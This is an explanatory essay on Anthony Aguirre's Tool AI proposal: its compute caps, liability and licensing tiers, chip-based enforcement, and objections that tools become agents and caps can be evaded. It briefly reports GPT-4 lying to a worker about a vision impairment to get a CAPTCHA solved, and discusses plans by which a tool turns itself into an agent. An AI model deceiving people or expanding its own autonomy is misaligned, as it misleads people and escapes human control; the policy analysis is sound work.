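# Objections to Anthony Aguirre's Tool AI proposal, and the replies to them

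## What Aguirre proposes and where critics object

In his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should stop companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and that industry should build controllable "Tool AI" instead. Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He co-founded and now runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The essay presents his own opinions, which he calls compatible with the institute's positions. The web version is dated 28 February 2025 and the PDF 5 March.

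AGI usually means AI at "human level", a phrase Aguirre thinks is poorly defined. People differ enormously in what they can do, and a machine may far surpass them at arithmetic while trailing them at something else. He therefore defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. An AGI combines all three, with intelligence at or above that of top human experts. Superintelligence is far beyond that, at a level even large groups of experts could not match.

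### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Autonomy is independence of action. Aguirre counts it as strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions with real effects, without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is breadth, meaning that the system performs tasks nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. Intelligence here means competence, and it is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

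In Aguirre's examples, AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, is strong in intelligence but does only one thing. A self-driving car has autonomy without generality. GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, has only generality. It will attempt almost any question, but Aguirre rates it below expert level, and it relies on its user to act. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned several different games, is strong in both generality and intelligence. In early 2025, Aguirre thought only humans combined all three properties.

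Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high capability, generality and autonomy, because a system that lacks any one of them keeps some protection in place. A narrow chess system may surprise its makers with a brilliant move, but it will only play chess. A passive system hands its output to a person, who decides what to do with it. A merely competent system does work that human experts can check. A system with all three properties has none of these protections. It could also do AI research, and so help to build a successor that nobody can control.

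Aguirre illustrates the problem of control with a chief executive who cannot follow everything in the company but still grasps the big picture, until everyone else there starts working a hundred times faster. He also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory that, roughly, a controller needs as many independent settings as the thing it controls has ways to vary. A human has far too few to control a superintelligence. Aguirre says that this only "approaches" a mathematical fact, since the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics.

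Tool AI is AI on the safe side of the line that people also meaningfully control. They have to stay closely involved in what the system does and make the key decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, its developer must guarantee limits on what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure with a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. Tool AI can therefore include some agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks by taking actions themselves), provided that they are narrow and controllable. It can still do harm, and Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

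Aguirre expects little to be lost by stopping there. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so some of the most useful scientific systems fall far below any limit he has in mind. A developer with a fixed budget could spend half of it on a general model and the other half on making that model superhuman in one field. Biologists with such tools would still find new medicines, though more slowly than an AGI might, and Aguirre calls the delay "a real cost". He answers that people could still choose to build AGI after waiting, but not after a catastrophe.

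### The four measures

In *Chapter 8* of the essay, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments require developers to report their use of compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system), cap that use, impose heavier legal liability on dangerous systems, and license powerful ones by tiers of risk. The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that a cap is a blunt tool and that, unless it were quite low, it probably would not prevent an AGI capable of disrupting society. He relies on liability and licensing for that.

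Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Developers would report every model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. At first they could give good-faith estimates each quarter, but later they would have to attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output. The totals would include compute used for fine-tuning and for preparing data by machine. If a small model is trained on the output of a large one, the compute behind the large one would count too. Trial models that a person looks at and discards would be excluded.

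The caps would start at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s in operation. The total cap is about fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, which was roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the time of writing, Aguirre believed no developer had reached it. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the rate cap corresponds to about 100,000 of them.

The rate cap restricts some kinds of system much more than others. Aguirre estimates that a model of GPT-4's type needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to handle text at human speed, so the cap would allow such a model to run at 10,000 to 100,000 times human speed. Models that reason at length before they answer need much more computation. By his estimate, OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and a competent person solves such a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds. To keep pace with that person,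 o3 would have needed around 10^20 FLOP/s, which is equal to the cap.

The two caps also work together. Dividing 10^27 by 10^20 gives 10^7 seconds, so a system running at the rate cap would use up the training cap in about 116 days. The limit still applies after training, because Aguirre words it as covering all the compute behind any output, including the compute spent on running the model. A system working at full rate on one long project, with each result feeding the next, would exhaust its allowance within 116 days, and sooner if its training had already used much of it. The tally of earlier steps stops wherever a person makes a significant change to the input, so developers would have some reason to keep people involved.

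Aguirre thinks liability is the measure governments could introduce fastest. Regulation is slow. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. In the meantime, a legislature could declare systems strong in all three properties "abnormally dangerous", a category that American law applies to explosives. Their developers and hosts would then face strict liability, which applies whether or not they were at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so an injured party could pursue everyone responsible for the system and leave them to divide the liability among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could halt activities that endanger the public.

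A developer could avoid all this by qualifying for a safe harbor, which would return it to ordinary fault-based liability. There are safe harbors for systems that are weak, narrow or passive, and for systems whose developer can guarantee that they are safe and controllable. The developer would have to make a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and get an agency or an accredited auditor to approve it. For a model that stays at least ten times below the caps (under 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s at the starting values), the developer would need only credible estimates of its compute. To count as passive, a system must remain largely unable to act by itself "even under modest modification", which is a demanding condition for any general model that a programmer can connect to other software.

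The licensing scheme sorts systems into five risk tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
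| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, with proof of controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

Aguirre places AlphaFold, a self-driving car and GPT-4 in RT-1, and MuZero in RT-2. RT-3 matters most for the later argument. Although Aguirre speaks of closing the gates to AGI, the only outright ban in the table is the one on compute. A company may build a system with all three properties if it can prove that the system is safe, and Aguirre expects companies to hold off because none can currently do so. The threshold for RT-3 is also lower than his definition of full AGI suggests, since a system only has to match human experts, not the best of them.

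### From an American pause to a treaty

In an appendix Aguirre gives one example of how governments could put the caps into force. It has four steps.

1. The US executive branch cites national security and asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request goes to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. Washington presses other countries to do the same, and lets them know that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
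2. Within about a year, the United States requires companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. It also sets rules for the makers of AI chips. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission to continue from a remote "governor", which receives data on how much the chips compute.
3. The United States, China and any other country with advanced chip manufacturing negotiate an agreement and create an agency on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members hold their own chip makers to rules at least as strict as the American ones. They restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that stay out, and members can get technical help.
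4. The chips begin to report directly to the international agency as well. The agency and the member states agree on limits that have legal force in each country. They can lower the limits to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if developers come up with provable guarantees of safety.

Only a handful of companies would have to cooperate at first, because few firms make the relevant chips. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Aguirre also says he would endorse *A Narrow Path*, a stricter plan that places all frontier AI development under a single international body, but he thinks it would take even more political will.

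Aguirre does not present the caps as permanent. He writes that over a decade, cheaper hardware will make them harder to maintain, and advances in algorithms may make them less relevant or force governments to tighten them. The caps are meant to give humanity time. It might later choose to build some form of AGI that it can control, or even to let machines run the world. Aguirre insists that people make such a choice with much better scientific understanding and after a global discussion, not during a race between companies.

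### The sequels and the objections

In "Control Inversion", which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed in his newsletter in November 2025 (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*), Aguirre has since argued that increasingly capable and autonomous AI will take power from its makers instead of giving it to them, so a race to build it defeats its own purpose. "A Better Path for AI" followed in May 2026, and the Future of Life Institute describes it as a framework that incorporates the principles of the 2025 essay. It keeps the same policy measures. According to the launch text, which Donline (2026) reposted in *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans*, the framework includes rules on responsibility that favor tools over agents, tiered oversight, compute governance and a fuller account of Tool AI.

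Critics of plans like this one make three main objections. First, economic pressure will turn tools into agents, because a system that acts by itself is worth more than one that waits for a person. Second, governments cannot enforce limits on compute across borders, and better algorithms would soon make the limits ineffective anyway. Third, a country that gives up AGI lets rivals that still pursue it take the lead.

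Few of these critics were writing about Aguirre. The writer Gwern Branwen made the argument about agents in 2016, nine years before Aguirre's essay. The other two arguments are standard replies to any proposal for limiting compute or pausing AI development. Aguirre partly accepts all three, admitting that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep passive, that the caps may need to fall as algorithms improve, and that no party can easily stop alone.

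The main critic to answer Aguirre by name is Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) defends what he calls capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, stopping or steering AI development for the sake of safety, and uses Aguirre's plan as an example of steering. Carlsmith disagrees with Aguirre about the trade-offs of doing without AGI, which he guesses "will bite harder" than advocates of such strategies tend to hope, though he doesn't estimate how much harder. He also writes at length about secret violations, countries that refuse to join and ceding ground to authoritarian regimes, but those objections address international restraint in general, not Aguirre's specific caps or tiers.

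## The objection that tools will be turned into agents

The best-known version of this objection is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It responds to an earlier idea of Tool AI, proposed in 2011 by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then do the driving. Tool AI in this sense leaves every action to people. Aguirre's category is wider because it also includes agents that are narrow and controllable.

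Gwern argues that agents will earn more than such tools, because agents can act faster and more cheaply than people, and that they will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions learns better.

### The economic argument

The first argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. If a person takes up half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, improving the firm's algorithm can at most double the speed of its decisions. More generally, if the person takes up a fraction h of the time, speeding up everything else can make decisions at most 1/h times as fast.

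The pressure to remove human review grows as the system gets faster. Suppose a system needs 60 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer needs 6 minutes to check it. Removing the lawyer cuts the total from 66 minutes to 60, and few firms would take the risk for that. If the system becomes ten times faster, removing the lawyer halves the total, from 12 minutes to 6. If it becomes a hundred times faster, removing the lawyer cuts the total from 6.6 minutes to 0.6, making the firm eleven times as fast. By then, Gwern argues, a firm may prefer an agent that is worse in other respects.

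People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that by around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and that the human contribution has since shrunk to preparing openings. He sees a similar trend in the American drone program, where the air force struggled to find enough pilots and human oversight risked becoming a formality.

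Gwern concedes that legal regulation and fear of disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. Since Aguirre proposes legal regulation, the economic argument does not refute him, though it indicates how strong the law would have to be. The arithmetic also assumes that a person checks every piece of work. Aguirre asks people to make the key decisions, and a lawyer who reads one contract in ten adds much less delay. But a firm with fast competitors has a reason to keep checking less often, and no obvious point at which to stop.

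### The capability argument

The second argument starts from a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it is a tool. So the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. Gwern adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

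Most of the essay is about where acting helps. Within a single calculation, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on (called attention), how long to keep computing and when to look something up. During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to use and how far to adjust the network after each one. It can also request data it lacks, such as more photos of cats for a classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat. On a toy problem from the research Gwern cites, a learner that picks its own examples needs about log(1/ε) of them to bring its error rate down to ε, while a learner that receives random examples needs about 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 examples against 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

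Other actions take place in an outside environment. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from the human games. A record of random arm movements would teach a robot almost nothing about gripping, since hardly any of them end in a grip. The robot has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again. Gwern admits that such systems are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

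Much of this argument does not count against Aguirre's proposal. He classes GPT-4 as non-autonomous even though it relies on attention, because choosing which words to concentrate on has no effect on the world. AlphaGo is one of his examples of Tool AI, although its self-play is one of Gwern's main examples of the benefits of agency. So a developer could use reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to build a narrow system and stay within Aguirre's rules. The argument does apply to his proposal when systems are general. If the best way to make a general model smarter is to let it attempt long tasks and learn from the results, developers will make it autonomous as a by-product of making it smarter.

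### Armstrong's argument about plans

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a much shorter argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anything else they have. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or could have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

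One reader objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that even if a tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan can still turn it into an agent. He also conceded that the concepts of tool and agent blur between the extremes, and that he had not yet worked out how far his toy example applies to real systems. The argument works only if the tool searches a huge range of plans, including plans about itself, and the owner approves the result. The indirect version seems the most plausible, because people can keep the formal right to decide but stop exercising it. Gwern describes the same thing in drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking.

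### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Companies have behaved much as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects evidence from 2025. In January OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft's developer conference focused on the "age of AI agents", and Google announced a system that learns from watching a person do a task once and then plans similar tasks. In July two OpenAI researchers reported that they had used the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself. The supplement also cites measurements by the organization METR, which show exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person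 a day or more.

The pressure to turn tools into agents varies by task, though. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Software is often verifiable because a program passes or fails its tests, so a company can train an agent on the results and let it run unattended. A ministry choosing a policy has no such test, and a human reviewer there may catch errors that nothing else would. In an earlier essay, *AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected people and organizations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. On that view, the lawyer who checks the contracts would keep that job, and many other people would move into similar ones.

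Some people in the industry also reject full autonomy in principle. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, writes in an article on interest.co.nz that his "Humanist Superintelligence" project must avoid an unbounded system with "total autonomy". He favors systems that are superhuman in a single domain, which is close to what Aguirre wants. But Microsoft also sells agents, and an agent with far less than total autonomy can still replace the person who approves each step.

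### Where the line falls

Aguirre concedes part of the objection in a note, where he writes that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system "that can't be easily turned autonomous". His tier scheme has the same difficulty, because it treats GPT-4 as non-autonomous even though strong autonomy includes many-step tasks that a system "can easily be made to perform". If Anyone Builds It quotes an OpenAI report in which GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out).

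Suppose a general model from late 2026 matches experts in many fields and answers questions in a chat window. As a passive system, it is strong in generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2. A programmer then writes a short script that sends the model a goal, runs whatever command the model returns, sends back the result and repeats until the work is done. Together, the model and script can carry out many-step tasks unsupervised. The combined system is therefore also strong in autonomy and belongs in RT-3, which requires proof of controllability that no developer can currently give.

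However, the script might take an afternoon to write. On a strict reading of "easily", the model already belonged in RT-3 before the programmer wrote it. Most leading general models would then face an effective ban, even if companies sold them only as chatbots. On a loose reading, a company could register a passive model in RT-2 and let its customers write the scripts. Aguirre leans toward the strict reading for widely available models, because he says regulators should assume that people will remove any guardrail they can. A company that runs its model on its own servers could refuse requests from such scripts, but it would have to distinguish them from the requests of customers who ask a lot of questions.

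Aguirre suggests two technical remedies. Developers could train "myopic" models with weak planning ability, or build oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do. Both would make the script less useful, but they would also make the model worse at work that customers pay for, so few developers would adopt them without a law that bound their competitors too. Gwern also objects on technical grounds that GPT-3 learned only to predict text and could still imitate agents well, so a model may develop the abilities an agent needs without any training in taking actions.

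Others distinguish tools from agents by how people use a model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and proposes that a third party certify how an agent behaves. A policy group called interface sorts agents into five levels. Users bear most of the liability at the lowest two, and it shifts toward developers as autonomy rises. *Acting with AI* (2026) sorts interactions between people and AI into three types. When a person uses the system purely as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. When the two plan together, courts would use the control test they apply to independent contractors. The third type is "autonomous drift", in which the system departs from what its user intended. Under any of these approaches, a chatbot could count as a tool until someone adds the script that makes it an agent. But the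 capable model would stay on the market, and adding the script would take an afternoon.

### Whether liability can offset the incentive

Aguirre's main answer to the economic pressure is a liability scheme that would make autonomy more expensive. An agent would have to earn enough to cover the harm it does, while tools would stay under milder rules. "A Better Path for AI" continues the idea under the name "autonomy-responsibility framework", according to the launch text that Donline reposted. In a podcast about the essay, the Future of Life Institute also lists external guardrails and limits on access, which would restrict an agent however much its developer could pay.

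For ordinary harms, liability should work fairly well. ARI, an American policy group, gives unauthorized purchases and damaging customer-service interactions as documented examples of harm from increasingly autonomous systems. A large company can pay for harms like these, but not for a catastrophe. Suppose autonomy adds $5 billion a year to a company's profits and brings a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so society is worse off. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $0.5 billion a year and it still expects to profit. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof.

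Aguirre accepts that liability has limits. He expects lawsuits under ordinary fault-based rules to take years and end in fines that are "inconsequential" to AI companies, which is why he would hold executives personally liable. He also writes that liability is "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk to the public, and wants regulators to do that instead. The threat of prison does not depend on a company's assets, but executives who think a disaster is unlikely may discount the threat. Injunctions are better suited to catastrophes because a judge can issue one before any harm occurs.

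The safe harbors also leave a gap, because a model can qualify for the compute exemption however autonomous it is. GPT-4 used about a fifth of the training compute that the exemption could allow. A company could build an agent on a model of that size, or on a better model trained with the same compute, and face only ordinary liability. The licensing tiers would still apply, but Aguirre expects them to take longer to introduce.

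Legislatures have not so far moved toward Aguirre's position on liability. AIhub reports that the European Union has withdrawn its AI Liability Directive, and that a proposed revision of the AI Act would delay meaningful enforcement until 2027–2028. In the United States, ARI's Iskandar Haykel recommends combining remediation, safe harbors and no-fault compensation to protect the public without discouraging innovation, whereas Aguirre wants liability to discourage some products altogether.

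### Composite systems and Barak's reply

Aguirre also proposes composite systems. A developer would connect several components, some of them ordinary software, so that people can follow what they do, rather than rely on one general model. No component would come close to AGI, and only the whole would be both general and highly capable. Aguirre cites Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" as one source. Gwern also cites Drexler, but for a view opposed to Gwern's own, that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Aguirre admits that composites might take more engineering than one large network, and he counts on compute caps to make them the practical choice.

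A composite keeps people in charge only if they check the work between its steps. The script and model in the earlier example are also a composite, and they count as an agent because nobody checks the work between steps. Putting people back brings back the delay, although readable components make checking faster. If the lawyer needs one minute instead of six, removing the lawyer from the fastest system makes the firm about 2.7 times as fast, instead of eleven times. That is still a strong incentive, but a law has a better chance of overcoming it.

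In reply to Gwern's capability argument, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that training a large model to predict fixed data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computation into intelligence, so the non-agentic model provides most of the intelligence even inside an agent. By his account, 99.9% of the compute for GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, and a light adapter turned it into a chatbot. He does not dispute that agents are useful or that companies will build them.

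If Barak is right, people who stick to tools can still have intelligent ones, which helps Aguirre. But by Barak's figure, converting a tool into an agent might also take little compute. For a model of GPT-4's size, a thousandth of the training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 H100 chips could perform in under six hours at full speed. The figure is also old, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, as one would expect from Gwern's argument.

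### How much tools can deliver

The pressure depends on how much buyers lose by staying with tools. Aguirre says that Tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that refining models of GPT-4's size, without building bigger ones, could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. Carlsmith expects the trade-offs to be worse than that, but he grants that narrower and less agentic systems could in principle provide many of the same benefits.

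Two of Aguirre's own notes lend Carlsmith some support. In one, Aguirre observes that driving seems like a narrow task, but a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. A narrow tool may therefore need considerable generality to work well. In the other, he cites modeling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues, in which automating parts of jobs raises productivity and wages up to a point, after which productivity keeps rising but wages collapse. Aguirre concludes that stopping at tools secures the productivity gains and preserves wages. But stopping there also gives up the later productivity gains, which companies have strong reason to want if the model is right.

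The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, has described a world that makes this choice. In its Tool AI Pathway, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers explore whether controllable systems with limited agency could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. They drew on interviews and comments from 13 people, including Aguirre and Korinek, but say this does not mean that any of them endorses the scenario. Petrini and Erkers designed it to be plausible under specific conditions, so it is not evidence that those conditions will hold. The forecasting site Metaculus has opened questions on the scenario's milestones, which may provide some evidence.

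Aguirre and Gwern also differ in that Aguirre considers what humanity wants, while Gwern considers market demand. A patient may get nearly everything she wants from a doctor with a good diagnostic tool. But by Aguirre's own account, AI companies stand to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing paid labor. An employer who wants to stop paying salaries gains much less from a tool that still needs an operator.

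## The objection that compute caps cannot be enforced or will not last

Aguirre counts on the law to hold back the demand for agents. The compute cap is the part of his law that leaves the least room for argument, because it is a specific number, 10^27 FLOP, while lawyers can dispute how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent. Critics doubt that anyone could enforce the cap in a country that wants to evade it. They also expect better algorithms to make it meaningless within a few years, even if everybody obeys.

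### How chips could enforce a cap

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Hardware is also harder to move across borders than software, and its supply chain depends on ASML, TSMC and the few companies that design AI chips and build hardware from them, including Nvidia, AMD and Google. Unlike uranium, chips can also have built-in security features. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, so an outside "governor" could tell which chip was answering.

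The governor locates a chip by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 km. Using several stations can narrow down the position. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a station in Singapore. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, rates this method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

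Other features would control what the chip does. The hardware would let a chip connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. This works because training a large model currently requires very fast links between chips. A metered license would let a chip do a fixed amount of computation, then stop it until the governor sends new permission. If that permission required signatures from both the US and Chinese governments, neither could run the chip without the other's consent. Attested training would produce cryptographic proof that a model was trained with particular code, particular data and a particular amount of compute.

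Aguirre points out that Apple can already lock a stolen phone remotely, and he thinks current AI chips contain the hardware for a first version of his scheme. The governor would not have access to the models.

### Smuggled chips and remote users

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, with discouraging results. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips reach unauthorized countries, though nobody knows how many. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each matched an H100 and someone gathered them all in one cluster, they could perform 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than four times Aguirre's rate cap. At full speed they would reach his cap on total computation in 26 days. In practice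 smuggled chips end up with many buyers, so this is an upper limit on what they could do.

Chip smugglers use various routes. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal, reported by Bloomberg, that sent $300 million worth of chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls, has so few resources that a crackdown has proved almost impossible.

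Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. Huang maintains that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

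A developer may not need to move the chips. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, spoke of reports that Chinese developers use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this use, because the chips would be where they are supposed to be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China.

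But export controls are harder to enforce than the treaty Aguirre wants would be. China has no reason to help the United States keep chips out of China, whereas under a treaty it would have agreed to inspect its own data centers. The record of chip smuggling therefore counts most heavily against the American pause that begins Aguirre's plan, and against any hope of keeping chips from countries that refuse to join.

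### What governments and Nvidia had done by late 2026

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. By 30 November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-center chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Nvidia announced that day that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It is also applying the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), addressed to senators, says that no company can stop smuggling alone.

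Congress may go further. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with security mechanisms and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

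In early December, negotiators were still deciding whether to include the act in the annual defense bill. Scott had just backed restrictions on chip sales to China for that bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports, citing Politico.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) reviews the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a first chip security mechanism, and could choose occasional site audits instead of signal timing. It might not require stronger mechanisms for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrive.

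Even if the act passes, it would enforce little of Aguirre's cap. It applies to chips that leave the United States, so it would not cover an American company training a model in Texas. Its basic requirement is to detect diversion, which doesn't involve measuring how much a chip computes. CSET concludes that signal timing, backed by physical inspections, would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, and that the cost of doing this would be feasible but not trivial. It also warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

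China also has ways to resist compute caps. The United States now licenses sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chip to Chinese buyers, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds the license conditions hard to audit once the chips are in China. Beijing can approve imports selectively or require buyers to purchase Chinese chips too. It could use the same power to block any chip with built-in, American-controlled limits on computing. Chinese manufacturers would then have a protected market for chips without those limits.

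### What the checks would miss

Signal timing, permitted connections and metering can all fail if the owner tampers with the chip. An owner could extract the secret key and have another device answer in the chip's place, or disconnect the chip from the governor, which requires no faked answers. Metering is the best protection against disconnection, since the chip stops when its license runs out, but companies have already sold huge numbers of chips that need no license. Aguirre could wait for newer chips to outnumber these. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reject that answer because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are also less confident than Aguirre about remote checks, which an owner might defeat by not updating the chip's firmware.

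Developers could also spread training over many sites. Aguirre's plan requires a governor's permission for clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more. A hundred clusters just below that size would together have almost 10^20 FLOP/s and could reach the cap on total training compute in about four months at full speed. Slow links between sites make this inefficient today. But the limit on connections will be much less effective if researchers find ways to train with less communication, and Carlsmith notes that more distributed computing is already possible.

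The compute total depends on honest records. Suppose a company trains a small model on text generated by a much larger one. The larger model's compute should count toward the total, but the company declares the text as purchased data. Attested training could prove that the company used that text, but not what had produced it. An auditor would have to trace the text through the records of another company, perhaps in another country.

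A government could also sign an agreement, build up its data centers and then expel the inspectors. Carlsmith thinks the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes may have to back any agreement, and suggests that countries could deliberately build approved data centers where others can destroy them. Metered licenses would give the other parties a milder first response, because they could withhold permission. But a state with the chips in its own laboratories might eventually break their protections.

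### The stricter agreement of Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence. Their draft closes several of these gaps but is much more restrictive. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those from 10^22 up to that limit. Both thresholds are a thousand times lower than their counterparts in Aguirre's plan. Training GPT-4 took twenty times as much compute as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models.

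The rules would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at full speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years, so someone with a single hidden group of this size could break the rules only slowly. With a hundred such groups, they could do it faster, provided the slow links between groups didn't hold them back.

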